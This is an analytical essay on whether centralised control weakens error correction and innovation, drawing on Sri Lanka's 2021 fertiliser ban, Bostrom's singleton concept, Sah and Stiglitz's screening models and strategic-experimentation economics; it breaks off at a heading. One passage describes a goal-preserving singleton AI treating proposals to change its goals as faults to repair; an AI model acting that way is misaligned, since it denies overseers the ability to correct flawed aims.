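# Does centralised control weaken error correction and improvement in political and AI systems?

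## What would it mean for a single controller to correct its own mistakes?

Under centralised control, one decision-making body has the final say over a whole domain, however varied, such as a country, a planet, or a group of AI programs working on a shared task. Under rivalry, two or more independent powers can overtake or replace one another, or draw away one another's people, with or without violence. Discussions of world government, economic planning and the design of AI systems all raise the question of whether a body with no rivals can still find and undo its bad decisions and keep improving. Rivals help to expose failures, but they also arm against one another, and conflict, meaning rivalry carried on by force or the threat of force, may do more harm than the failures it exposes.

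One policy failure that helps answer this question began on 22 April 2021, when Gotabaya Rajapaksa, then president of Sri Lanka, announced a ban on importing chemical fertilisers and pesticides. Earlier plans had been gradual. In September 2020 the agriculture minister was still proposing to raise the use of organic fertiliser by up to 30 per cent over three years, according to *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* (Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues, 2025). The government justified the ban on public health grounds. The ban was also expected to save about $400 million a year in fertiliser imports and subsidies when the country was close to bankruptcy.

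Sri Lanka had been importing more than 95 per cent of its fertiliser. *When an entire country loses access to fertiliser* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2026) shows that import volumes fell by over 99 per cent within four months, and that organic substitutes never made up more than 4 per cent of the supply. Rice yields in the main growing season fell by about 25 per cent after allowing for weather. The paper uses a model to estimate that the average loss was equivalent to a 7.3 per cent fall in income, and the loss to farmers to a fall of around 19.5 per cent. It also estimates that agricultural exports fell by $596 million, so the ban, which was meant to save foreign currency, probably caused a net loss of it. The government lifted the ban on 24 November, seven months after announcing it.

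Now suppose that a world authority had adopted the same policy. It would have had to stop the manufacture of fertiliser, because there would have been no imports to ban. *Trade Policy and Access to Intermediate Inputs* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2026) cites an estimate that chemical fertilisers support about 48 per cent of the world's population. That many people would not necessarily starve, because wages, crop prices and planting all adjust when a whole economy loses fertiliser. In the Sri Lankan model, this adjustment offsets 39 per cent of the fall in rice production. But Sri Lanka also bought rice abroad, could ask foreign aid agencies for help with fertiliser, and in 2023 obtained a $3 billion loan from the International Monetary Fund. The world authority would have had no seller, donor or lender outside its own territory.

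### The singleton

The limiting case of centralised control is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency has at least the power to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and the power to effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

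The definition of a singleton covers more than dictatorships. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, and even a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers reward one another for keeping it. A singleton may contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives may set its goals. It might enforce only a few background conditions and be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom also warns against assuming that it would be as rigid and unimaginative as people think large bureaucracies are. But an ordinary world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth, because a singleton must face no power able to threaten it.

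Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he values the ability of a good one to solve coordination problems such as arms races. But he also warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad rather than one state among many, and that several processes that limit the damage in a divided world would stop working.

### Four steps of correction

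To judge what those processes contribute, it helps to break error correction into steps:

1. **Notice.** Somebody recognises that results are bad and that the decision is to blame.
2. **Admit.** The people with power to act accept that the decision was wrong.
3. **Try an alternative.** Somebody puts a different option into practice.
4. **Replace.** The better option takes over from the bad decision, or a new decider takes over from one who will not change course.

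In Sri Lanka, people noticed the problems with the agrochemical ban well before the government admitted them. In May 2021 a subsistence farmer was already warning on a citizen-journalism website of shortages and riots. By July, 85 per cent of farmers in a survey expected smaller harvests, according to Verité Research's *Sri Lanka’s Plunge Into Organic Farming Brings Disaster*. The government dismissed an agricultural scientist who had raised concerns about the ban, according to Global Voices' *Sri Lanka sacks agricultural scientist for raising concerns over agro-chemical ban* (2021).

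Meanwhile, officials looked for alternatives that would let them keep the ban. They ordered 99,000 tons of seaweed compost from China, then rejected the shipment over microbial safety. Drechsel and colleagues later calculated that, even with several years of investment, domestic organic material could not have met the nitrogen needs of the rice crop alone, so the only workable option was to return to the banned fertiliser.

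The government did not reverse the fertiliser ban until November, and even then a shortage of foreign currency kept fertiliser scarce. Rajapaksa resigned in 2022, after crowds stormed the President's House. Farmers had been among the first groups to protest, according to Mongabay's *How Sri Lanka's forced organic transition crippled its tea industry* (2022), but the resignation was not simply a response to the ban. The economic crisis had begun in 2019, before the ban, and Land and Climate Review's *Why was organic policy blamed for Sri Lanka’s financial crisis?* objects to commentary that blamed the ban for the whole collapse.

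Most of this happened inside the country, where farmers, planters and newspapers noticed the damage and pressed the government to change course. A world authority with similar farmers and a similar press might have reversed course about as fast, so the case is weak evidence that a government needs foreign rivals to notice a disaster of this size. It is better evidence that foreign rivals help by keeping alternatives available, because foreign factories kept making fertiliser throughout the ban, while a world authority would have had to reopen its own.

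### What other powers add

Bostrom names five protective processes that depend on the existence of other powers. They serve different steps.

A state that stagnates, or adopts a ruinous economic system, falls behind its competitors. The widening gap helps people notice the failure. If the gap grows large enough, more successful states displace the failing one, and its policies lose influence. This replacement needs nobody's consent, but it can take generations.

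Other states may invade or otherwise intervene. This can replace a government even if it hasn't noticed or admitted its mistakes. But intervention is an unreliable way to correct mistakes, because an invader needs only superior strength to win and may have worse policies than the government it replaces.

Emigration is a sign of failure that a government finds hard to hide, and losing workers and taxpayers gives it a reason to admit the problem. Emigrants can also try an alternative without asking permission. But emigration protects only people who can afford to leave. One Sri Lankan tea picker, after more than twenty years at the same factory, told Mongabay that she had nothing to leave with and nowhere to go.

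Methods developed elsewhere eventually reach a stagnant state, so a society that has stopped inventing can still find alternatives by adopting what others have invented.

A neighbouring society that is doing better can inspire reform or revolution. It helps people see that their own condition is not inevitable, and it offers them a tested alternative.

There is good evidence that foreign examples matter even where internal checks work well. *Benchmarking across Borders* (Kayser and Peress, 2012) separates economic growth and unemployment into a part common to many countries and a part specific to each. Across a wide variety of democracies, voters rewarded or punished governments more for the domestic part of growth than for the international part. Growth relative to other countries had up to twice the effect of national growth. Few voters seem to make this comparison themselves; the tests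 suggest that the media make it for them when reporting on the economy. Elections are an internal check, but they rely partly on information from abroad.

Voters under an elected world government would lose that yardstick. They could compare regions with one another, but if a policy harmed every region equally, they could compare the present only with the past. It is uncertain how much this would weaken elections. When many economies shrink together, voters turn against their governments much less often. This may be reasonable, because no single government caused a worldwide slump. A world government might well have caused it, and its voters might learn to judge it more harshly, but no existing electorate provides evidence of whether they would.

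All five processes can work even when a government never admits a mistake. Bostrom thinks none of them would operate in a bad singleton, though he adds that a good one might deliberately keep different societies within it.

### Correcting a decision and continuing to improve

Sri Lanka corrected its mistake by returning to what it had done before. That was an achievement, but a limited one, because a government could promptly reverse every failed policy while its country's farmers used the same methods for five hundred years. To keep improving, a society has to find options better than any it already knows. If it doesn't find them, nobody can point to the failure, because nobody has seen what was missed.

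A common account of how improvement happens without foresight borrows from evolution. In 1965 Donald T. Campbell published "Variation and Selective Retention in Sociocultural Systems", which Richerson and Boyd (2000), in *Evolution*, count among the earliest and most influential papers to apply Darwinian theory to culture. The account requires variation, selection and retention. Variation means that people or groups do things differently; for example, one village sows early and another late. Selection means that some variants spread and others disappear because of how they perform, as when late sowers lose their crop and copy their neighbours or give up farming. Retention means that what succeeded persists in habits, teaching, records or law, so the next round starts from there even if no villager understands why early sowing works.

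A single controller can allow all of this among its farms, laboratories and provinces, but it cannot subject itself to the process because there is only one of it. Prosocial World (2024) argues that social systems can evolve into units that function well as wholes only when selection between systems is strong enough to counteract disruptive selection within them. If so, there would be no selection between systems to weed out a single controller whose officials had learned to serve themselves.

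The argument has a gap, because a system that did not evolve to work well might still work well by design. The comparison with biology is also loose. States are few, they seldom die, and they can adopt one another's policies during their existence, which organisms cannot do with genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* says that drawing analogies between cultural change and biological evolution is far from settling the philosophical questions.

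A more basic difficulty is that selection favours whatever spreads, whether or not it is good for anyone. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future" in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of agriculture is a precedent, since competitive pressure brought it about without anyone deciding on it. Assadi thinks three things could in principle stop such pressure: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. The absence of rivals would therefore remove a source of both improvement and harm, and which is larger depends on what competition would have selected for.

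### Repairing deviations

Engineers use "error correction" in a narrower sense that is easy to confuse with the broader one. A storage system that corrects errors holds redundant information about a file, detects when some of the data have changed, and restores them. It cannot evaluate whether the file was worth keeping. Goal preservation is the same process applied to a system's aims. The system detects departures from its goals and repairs them.

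The confusion appears in an online discussion, *A Brief Chat on World Government*, where one participant argues that a singleton AI "can use lots of error correction on itself". It may be able to, and this would help prevent its aims from drifting by accident, but it would not fix aims that were wrong from the start. If the Sri Lankan government had been much better at catching fertiliser smugglers, it would have corrected more deviations from its fertiliser ban, but the ban itself was the mistake, and enforcing it better would have done more damage. To fix bad collective decisions, error correction must be able to change the decision itself, and sometimes the goal behind it. A system that is very good at preserving its goals may be very bad at this, because it will treat a proposal to change them as a fault to repair.

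### Powers, checks and shared mistakes

Arguments about centralisation often fail to distinguish three things that can change separately: how many independent powers there are, what checks exist inside each one, and how likely the checkers are to make the same mistakes.

A world republic with elections, courts and a free press would have many internal checks despite being a single power, while a world of two hundred dictatorships would have hardly any. Bostrom's protective processes require more than one power, so the republic would lack them however well its courts worked. Most of the pressure that ended Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban came from internal checks, and there would have been less of it if the government had controlled every newspaper, even with the same neighbouring countries.

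Correlated errors, mistakes that several decision-makers tend to make together, can defeat either kind of protection. If every government had banned fertiliser in the same year on the same advice, two hundred independent states would have had no spare rice to sell one another and no better harvest to compare with their own.

The same thing can happen inside a country. Drechsel and colleagues recount that most Sri Lankan media welcomed the ban at first and that opposition grew later, chiefly in private newspapers. But in one survey, published in 2023, only 3 per cent of farmers welcomed a complete switch to organic methods. Hindsight may have influenced some answers, but the predictions from the summer of 2021 are consistent with the result. Farmers knew their own soil and stood to lose their own crops, so their judgement did not rest on the official case for the ban, whereas a newspaper that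 repeats a ministry's reasoning adds very little independent judgement.

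## Do more decision-makers mean fewer errors?

Adding a second decision-maker can make a group's decisions worse, even if both people examine every proposal independently and each is right more often than not. Whether it does depends on what happens when they disagree and on how much harm a bad decision does.

### Two screeners

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, used a simple model to compare two ways of arranging fallible screeners, who might be officials, firms or whole organisations. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau passes the projects it approves to a higher bureau, which must also approve them before they go ahead. In a polyarchy, each project arrives at one of two firms, and if that firm rejects it, the other can still accept it, so a project needs only one approval.

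Sah and Stiglitz were thinking of bureaucratic and market economies, but their terms "hierarchy" and "polyarchy" describe approval rules, not the number of independent powers. A single government runs a polyarchy if any one of its ten research councils can fund a project. A treaty that takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it works like a hierarchy, because each sovereign state can veto it.

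Let p be the probability that a screener approves a given project, and suppose that the screeners judge independently. A hierarchy accepts the project only if both bureaus approve it, which has probability p². A polyarchy accepts it if either firm approves it. The first firm approves it with probability p, and the probability that the first rejects it and the second approves it is (1 − p)p, so the total is p(2 − p). This exceeds p² by 2p(1 − p), so a polyarchy rejects fewer good projects but also accepts more bad ones.

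For example, take 100 projects, of which half are good and half bad. Each screener approves a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. The polyarchy passes 96 per cent of the good projects and 51 per cent of the bad ones, or 48 good and 25.5 bad on average. The hierarchy passes 64 per cent and 9 per cent, or 32 good and 4.5 bad. Suppose that each good project earns one unit:

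- If a bad project costs one unit, the hierarchy wins, with a net gain of 27.5 against 22.5.
- If a bad project costs half a unit, the polyarchy wins, with 35.25 against 29.75.
- If a bad project costs ten units, both lose, but the hierarchy loses 13 and the polyarchy 207.

This is because the two arrangements differ only over projects with mixed reviews, which the polyarchy accepts and the hierarchy rejects. In the example, 16 good projects and 21 bad ones get mixed reviews. Accepting them all is worthwhile only if a bad project loses less than 16/21, or about 76 per cent, of what a good one earns. When good and bad projects are equally common and a bad one loses as much as a good one earns, the polyarchy does better if a screener is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. Here the screeners reject 20 per cent of good projects and accept 30 per cent of bad ones, so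 the hierarchy does better.

A lone screener would pass 40 good projects and 15 bad ones, for a net gain of 25 if a bad project loses as much as a good one gains. That is more than the two-screener polyarchy earns but less than the hierarchy earns. The difference matters for centralised control because a ruler who can overrule everybody is a lone screener, however many ranks of officials there are below. Such a ruler would let through 30 per cent of bad projects, instead of the 9 per cent that would pass if ministers could stop a bad plan, as in a hierarchy.

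### When the screeners are too cautious

Screeners may be much worse at judging new ideas than familiar ones. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, Sah (1991) conjectures that people often reject even very good projects when they have nothing similar to compare them with. Suppose that screeners approve only 20 per cent of good projects and 10 per cent of bad ones. If a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, the polyarchy gains 8.5 units from the same 100 projects and the hierarchy only 1.5.

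In one of Sah's examples, almost all the major office equipment companies failed to see an attractive market for photocopying, and Xerox was the exception. He also cites Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing financial derivatives, which two journals rejected before it became a landmark of economics. But one of those journals, the *Journal of Political Economy*, later accepted the paper, so this example shows a single gatekeeper reversing its own decision as well as the value of having several.

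In practice, screeners would probably adjust their standards to the system they work in. A firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will recheck its approvals and that some of the projects it sees are another firm's rejects, so it should demand stronger evidence. A bureau in a hierarchy can be more lenient. Sah and Stiglitz worked out a case in which the screeners in both systems choose their standards to maximise profit. The polyarchy earned more whenever good projects made up less than half of the total. Under the fixed error rates assumed so far, a worse set of projects favoured the hierarchy, so the adjustment reverses that result.

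Bad ideas probably outnumber good ones, which makes this a serious argument for polyarchy. But the calculation assumes equal gains and losses, so it does not show what to do when a bad project costs ten times what a good one earns. It also assumes a particular distribution of errors, and that screeners know how good the projects are overall and can work out how strict the other screeners will be.

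### Committees

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied committees of n members that accept a project if at least k members approve it. The threshold k can range from 1, the acceptance rule of a polyarchy, to n, the acceptance rule of a hierarchy. Majority rule is best when members are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one and accepting every project without looking would break even. If the projects get worse, the committee should require more approvals.

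The table applies these rules to the 100 projects from the first example, where each screener approves 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones. It leaves out the cost of screening.

| Approval needed | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Net gain if a bad project costs 0.5 | Net gain if it costs 1 | Net gain if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone screener | 40 | 15 | 32.5 | 25 | −110 |
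| Either of two (polyarchy) | 48 | 25.5 | 35.25 | 22.5 | −207 |
| Both of two (hierarchy) | 32 | 4.5 | 29.75 | 27.5 | −13 |
| Any two of three | 44.8 | 10.8 | 39.4 | 34 | −63.2 |
| All three | 25.6 | 1.35 | 24.9 | 24.25 | 12.1 |

A majority of three does best at low and equal stakes. Unanimity does best only when bad projects are very costly, and the third veto then turns the hierarchy's loss into a gain. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the same models, likewise finds that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually not the best arrangement.

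Extra screening takes time and money, however. In a committee of three, every member examines every project, which makes 300 examinations. The two-level hierarchy needs only about 155, because the higher bureau never sees what the lower one has rejected, and the polyarchy needs about 145. If screening took no time or money, a committee could be made so large that a majority of screeners like those in the example would accept nearly all the good projects and hardly any of the bad ones. Perfection would require an unlimited number of evaluators, as Sah and Stiglitz point out, and the evaluators' errors would have to stay independent.

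### The unilateralist's curse

The worst result in the table is the polyarchy's loss of 207, which occurs when any one decision-maker can go ahead and a mistake is very harmful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines this situation when the harm falls on everybody affected. In one hypothetical case, each of twenty technologically advanced nations could cool the Earth by releasing sulphate aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and releases the aerosols, lowering the temperature of the whole world.

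The nations in this story can all be unselfish and careful. Each estimates the action's value to everyone, with some random error, and acts if its estimate is positive. If p is the probability that one agent mistakes a harmful action for a beneficial one, the probability that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for a polyarchy with N members. Bostrom and colleagues consider an action whose true value is −1 when the typical error in an estimate (its standard deviation) is 1. A single agent would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the probability that at least one does is about 50 per cent, and with twenty, by the same formula, it is 97 per cent.

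In 1859, for example, Thomas Austin released a few European rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, and only one of them had to expect little harm for it to happen. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

Vetoes create the opposite problem. When every agent must consent, the most pessimistic one decides, so good initiatives fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. If each of five members independently had an 80% chance of approving a good proposal, only about a third of good proposals would pass.

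Agents can reduce the curse without creating a central authority by sharing their evidence or by demanding a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, each of two agents should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. A group could instead hand the decision to one member. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, considers a rule that the tallest person decides. This removes the bias towards action, because adding agents no longer adds chances to go wrong, but the tallest person can still make mistakes. In the numerical case above, the rule reduces the probability of a harmful action from 97 per cent to 16 per cent. The 2013 paper favours deference to laws and institutions, including democratic ones, over deference to an arbitrary individual.

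*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that society already discourages people from acting alone, through punishment, loyalty and conformity. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues, who admit that history does not clearly show that more conformity would have helped, since mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress. The essay's examples include Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. These cases were chosen because they turned out well, so they cannot show how often acting alone is beneficial, but they do show that a rule against it would block some beneficial actions.

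Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics and asks where the curse matters. A researcher who finds a promising but possibly dangerous malaria drug should usually send it on for testing, because later stages exist to catch the dangers. An entrepreneur with an idea that most people think worthless will probably fail, but the market benefits from such attempts. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, badly regulated fields and new technologies, where no later check will catch the error. His examples fit the arithmetic of the table. Letting anyone proceed works well when failures do little harm, and starting with an early trial followed by later checks limits the harm. Countries that voted against a stratospheric aerosol programme have no such protection from it.

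### Dividing authority

Many decisions affect only part of the world at a time. A province can reform its schools while its neighbours keep theirs, so the national result is a kind of average across provinces. Sah applied this idea to political systems, treating authority over society as divided among officials, leaders and planners. He called a society more centralised if fewer people shared that authority.

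Sah's analogy is a fortune divided equally among investment managers. The managers act independently and come at random from the same pool, and splitting the fortune makes it neither easier nor harder to manage. Hiring more managers does not change the expected return, but the total varies less because each manager's talent or incompetence affects a smaller share of the fortune. A centralised society should therefore perform as well on average as a less centralised one, but with larger successes and failures. Sah mentions Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew and Uganda under Idi Amin as the two extremes.

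He does not claim that real societies have equal averages. But he argues that his theory fits the record of developing countries after the Second World War, most of which had highly centralised governments and did poorly, with a few striking exceptions. This evidence is ambiguous, because higher volatility alone should produce roughly as many great successes as great failures. A record of many failures and few successes suggests that centralisation also lowered the average, or that these countries had other problems in common. A better test is to compare how much growth varies under different kinds of government, as economists have since done.

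Higher volatility can itself lower average performance over time. Sah considers an economy that suffers lasting damage if its capital falls below some threshold, with no comparable gain in good years. For instance, when a country loses its credit rating, borrowing becomes very expensive, half-finished projects stop, and industry and banking may suffer for years. A centralised society is more likely to fall below the threshold, and one bad dictator may do enough harm to hold back several successors.

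Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, find that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people make the appointments. Suppose, for example, that an organisation has two managers, and that a good manager picks a good successor 80 per cent of the time and a bad one does so 40 per cent of the time. In the long run, two-thirds of managers are good, whoever does the appointing. If each manager picks their own successor, both posts go to bad managers about 11 per cent of the time. If one manager fills both posts, this happens about 15 per cent of the time, because one bad appointer affects both posts. The chance of two good managers also rises, from 44 to 48 per cent. Sah adds that if each additional good manager contributes less than the one before, this wider spread lowers expected output.

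### Coordination and merit

Defenders of central authority have long replied that it can coordinate decisions. Lenin hoped that the whole of society would become "a single office and a single factory", and advocates of Soviet collective farming expected large savings from putting one authority in charge of decisions such as where to send tractors. Sah accepts that such gains may exist. But coordination requires communication, which distorts information, and it causes delays because some decisions have to wait for others. These delays do more harm when circumstances change quickly. Even large savings may not make up for a greater risk of falling below the threshold.

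The other reply is that a society with few rulers can choose them more carefully. China selected officials by examination for most of two millennia, and Britain recruited small elite services to govern its colonies. Sah agrees that examinations are better than bribery and nepotism. His first objection is that candidates learn to pass the test, so over time it rewards coaching more than ability. His more important objection is that nobody can foresee which abilities a society will need, and selection methods change more slowly than those needs. A larger group of decision-makers is more likely to include somebody suited to new conditions.

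These answers show that coordination and careful selection have limits, but Sah doesn't estimate how much they help within those limits. A good examination might raise the average quality of rulers enough to justify the extra volatility.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Dividing authority reduces volatility only as far as the errors differ. Suppose that n decision-makers each control an equal share of the total, that the standard deviation of each one's results is s, and that the correlation between any two of them is r. A correlation of 0 means that one decision-maker's result tells nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together. The variance of the average, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

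s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding decision-makers shrinks the term (1 − r)/n but not the term r, so the total can't fall below r however many are added.

Suppose that each decision-maker's results have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points of growth. With sixteen independent decision-makers, the standard deviation of the average is 1 point. If the correlation r between their results is 0.5, it is about 2.9 points, and adding more decision-makers cannot reduce it below about 2.8, the same as for two independent ones.

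The effect on disasters is larger still. If growth is normally distributed with an average of 2 per cent, and a fall in output of at least 4 per cent ruins a country's credit, then a country with one decision-maker would face ruin in about one year in 15. With sixteen decision-makers whose results have a correlation of 0.5, this would happen in about one year in 50, and with sixteen independent ones it would practically never happen.

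Correlation also weakens vetoes. In the example with two screeners, independent bureaus let through 9 per cent of bad projects, but bureaus whose verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 let through 19.5 per cent. When bad projects cost ten units each, this raises the hierarchy's loss from 13 to 61.5. In a polyarchy, fewer bad projects get through when verdicts are correlated, because the second firm tends to reject what the first rejected. Correlation also weakens the unilateralist's curse. Twenty nations that always made the same mistake would be no more likely to release aerosols wrongly than one nation.

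Advisers may share an education, a source of data or a fear of contradicting their colleagues. Sah notes that people who discuss evidence often adjust their interpretations to fit the group, even when nobody pays them to conform. So discussion lets decision-makers pool what they know, but it can also make their errors more correlated. Different AI models also make the same mistakes, and researchers have measured how often this happens.

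### What the models leave out

In all these models the decision-makers want the same thing and differ only in judgement. Real rulers may pursue their own interests, but Sah and Stiglitz deliberately set incentives aside. They also assume that the value of one project does not depend on which others go ahead. That assumption fails in an arms race, where one state's new weapons reduce the value of another's, so the models cannot show whether the benefit of having several independent powers outweighs the harm from conflict between them.

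The screening models also assume a fixed set of projects, but inventors respond to the people who judge their work. If a system almost always rejects unfamiliar ideas, Sah expects inventors to stop producing them. The screeners may then look more accurate than they are, because nobody brings them ideas that are difficult to judge.

Finally, the models cover screening, which comes before all four steps of correction, so they measure how many mistakes a system makes and not how long it takes to correct them. A country that adopted twice as many bad policies but reversed each within a year could suffer less than one whose mistakes lasted a decade. Wrong rejections are especially hard to correct, because an organisation usually doesn't find out how a project it turned down would have performed. Another organisation can provide that information by trying the project, as Xerox did for the companies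 that had rejected photocopying.

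## Does one controller experiment less than many rivals?

Trying an unfamiliar option takes time and money that could have gone to the best option so far. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) described this as a trade-off between exploration, which includes search and experiment, and exploitation, which means using and refining what an organisation already knows. An organisation that only explores ends up with many half-developed ideas and no particular skill, while one that only exploits may settle permanently on a second-rate method.

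March thought that organisations tend to explore too little. Exploiting familiar methods brings benefits sooner and more reliably than exploring new ones, and it is easier to see what produced those benefits. Familiar methods also improve with practice, so an organisation can become so skilled at an inferior method that a better one looks like a failure when first tried. Firms with many competitors have this problem too, so the question is whether a single controller has it worse.

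### Learning without rivals

March simulated an organisation with 50 members and a set of official beliefs, called the code. The beliefs are about 30 yes-or-no facts. Members start with random beliefs and the code starts blank. In each round, members adopt some of the code's beliefs, and the organisation revises the code towards the majority view among the members who are right more often than the code.

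Nobody in the simulation observes the world directly, so all improvement comes from differences between members. Once everyone agrees with the code, learning stops, whether or not the code is right. The organisation's beliefs ended up most accurate when it revised the code quickly but its members adopted the code slowly. Slow learners kept their differing beliefs long enough for the organisation to add the correct ones to the code.

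March then let the world change, giving each fact a 2 per cent chance of flipping in every round. With a fixed membership, the code became more accurate for a while and then declined until it was no better than guesswork. When each member had a 10 per cent chance per round of being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs, the code stayed moderately accurate. The newcomers knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, and they helped only because they disagreed. March adds that newcomers would help much less if the organisation recruited people who already shared its beliefs.

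March's organisation has no rivals, yet it can keep learning in a changing world as long as dissenters keep arriving. That is encouraging for centralised control, but a ruler who picks officials for their orthodoxy keeps dissenters out. Real governments also often promote the wrong people, whereas March's organisation can always identify which members know more than the code.

March also argues that several independent projects may beat a single coordinated one when only the best result counts. Coordination raises the average result but narrows the spread. Suppose project results are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten independent projects will score about 1.54 on average, so a coordinated project with the same total budget would need an average of 1.54 to match it. If the ten teams share a theory or training, so that the correlation between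 their results is 0.5, the best will average only about 1.09. One government can fund ten teams as easily as ten governments can fund one each, but it may find it harder to keep the teams different.

### Why independent parties may explore too little

Economists have a strong argument that a central planner would explore more than independent parties. It comes from the two-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, in which a player repeatedly chooses between a safe arm with a known payoff and a risky arm that may be better or worse. The player can learn about the risky arm only by playing it. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended the problem to many players who can watch one another's results, so each is tempted to let the others experiment. Bolton and Harris also found an opposing effect, in which a player experiments more now because good early results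 will encourage others to experiment later.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, studied a simpler version, which they illustrate with health authorities deciding how many patients should receive a new drug. Only a good drug produces breakthroughs, which arrive at random times, so one breakthrough anywhere proves that the drug is good and everyone adopts it. Without one, everyone gradually loses confidence in the drug.

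Let s be the return from the old drug and g the average return from the new one if it is good. Let μ be the rate at which the authorities discount future benefits, divided by the rate at which a single authority using a good drug has breakthroughs. A planner in charge of N authorities should keep testing until the probability that the drug is good falls to

p* = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs).

Suppose a good new drug is worth twice as much as the old one, the discount rate is 10 per cent a year, and a single authority using a good drug would have a breakthrough about once in ten years, so that μ = 1. An authority on its own should give up when the probability that the new drug is good falls to 1/3, but a planner with ten authorities should persist until it falls to 1/12, because all ten will benefit from a discovery.

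Ten independent authorities do no better than one. When they all follow the same strategy, they stop testing once the probability that the drug is good falls to 1/3, however many of them there are, because each bears the whole cost of its own testing and gets everyone else's results free. If they start with an even chance that the drug is good, they do the equivalent of about 7 years of testing by one authority before giving up. The planner does about 24 years' worth, which takes ten authorities testing at once less than two and a half years. The independent authorities abandon a good drug half the time, compared with about 9 per cent of the time for the planner.

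This result depends on how the players behave. Keller and colleagues show that authorities who take turns, in smaller and smaller steps, can get close to the planner's total amount of testing, though more slowly. In *Overcoming Freeriding in Bandit Games*, Hörner, Klein and Rady prove that fully efficient outcomes are possible in a broad class of these games, including Bolton and Harris's, if players' strategies can depend on more than their current beliefs about the risky arm. So independent parties risk free-riding, but they can sometimes overcome it without a planner.

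The case for the planner has two bigger gaps. One is that the health authorities are independent but not rivals, because none loses anything when another succeeds first. They lack the incentive to explore that a company has when it expects a patent, or that a state has when it fears falling behind.

The authorities also all start with the same opinion of the drug. Suppose the planner puts the chance that it is good at 5 per cent. That is below 1/12, so nobody will test it. Among ten independent authorities with different opinions, one that puts the chance at 40 per cent will test it, and the others can copy it if the drug succeeds. A planner will therefore test the ideas it takes seriously more thoroughly than independent authorities would, but it won't test ideas it dismisses. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, independent authorities work like a polyarchy when starting experiments, because only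 one of them needs to approve.

### Federal systems

In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis wrote that a single courageous state could "serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country. Strumpf's *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002) gives a reason to agree. In Strumpf's model, a central government can consider only one experiment at a time, while local governments can try several. Each learns more from trying something new than from repeating a neighbour's experiment, so free-riding on neighbours' results can encourage variety.

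In *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, Cai and Treisman (2007) model how politicians seek votes and find that elections usually produce too much experimentation under a central government and too little under decentralisation. This reverses Brandeis's view, but it supports neither system, since too much experimentation is also wasteful.

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) examines which policies states choose to test, as well as how many. In its model, two districts have different political preferences. A test costs k and succeeds with probability p, and success makes the policy worth one unit more to any district that uses it. After seeing the results, each district can keep its own policy or copy the other's.

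Suppose that p = 0.5 and k = 0.4 and, for now, that the districts want the same thing. If one runs a test, the other can copy a success and gain 0.5 on average without testing. Running its own test as well would raise its chance of getting a successful policy to 0.75, but its average gain after subtracting k would be only 0.35. So it free-rides, even though the two districts together would gain 0.7 from two tests and only 0.6 from one.

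Districts with different preferences free-ride less, because a neighbour's successful policy suits them less well. But this also gives each district a reason to make its experiments unattractive to the other. Callander and Harstad find that districts choose policies further apart than their own preferences would justify, accepting a worse policy at home to discourage copying. Ideally, they would test policies closer to the middle than their own preferences, so that both could use the results.

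Their remedy is to let a central government impose one of the tested policies on both districts afterwards. This harms the district that has to adopt a policy it likes less. But because both districts expect it, the earlier stage becomes a tournament. Each district wants its own policy to win, so it has a reason to run tests and to choose a policy the other would find acceptable. Callander told Stanford GSB (2015) that the back-and-forth between American states and the federal government "creates the right incentives for experimentation".

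A world government could run such a tournament among its provinces, so the argument doesn't require rival states. But the provinces would need real freedom to set their own policies before the centre chose among them, and each round of harmonisation leaves them fewer policies to set.

### Trials under one government

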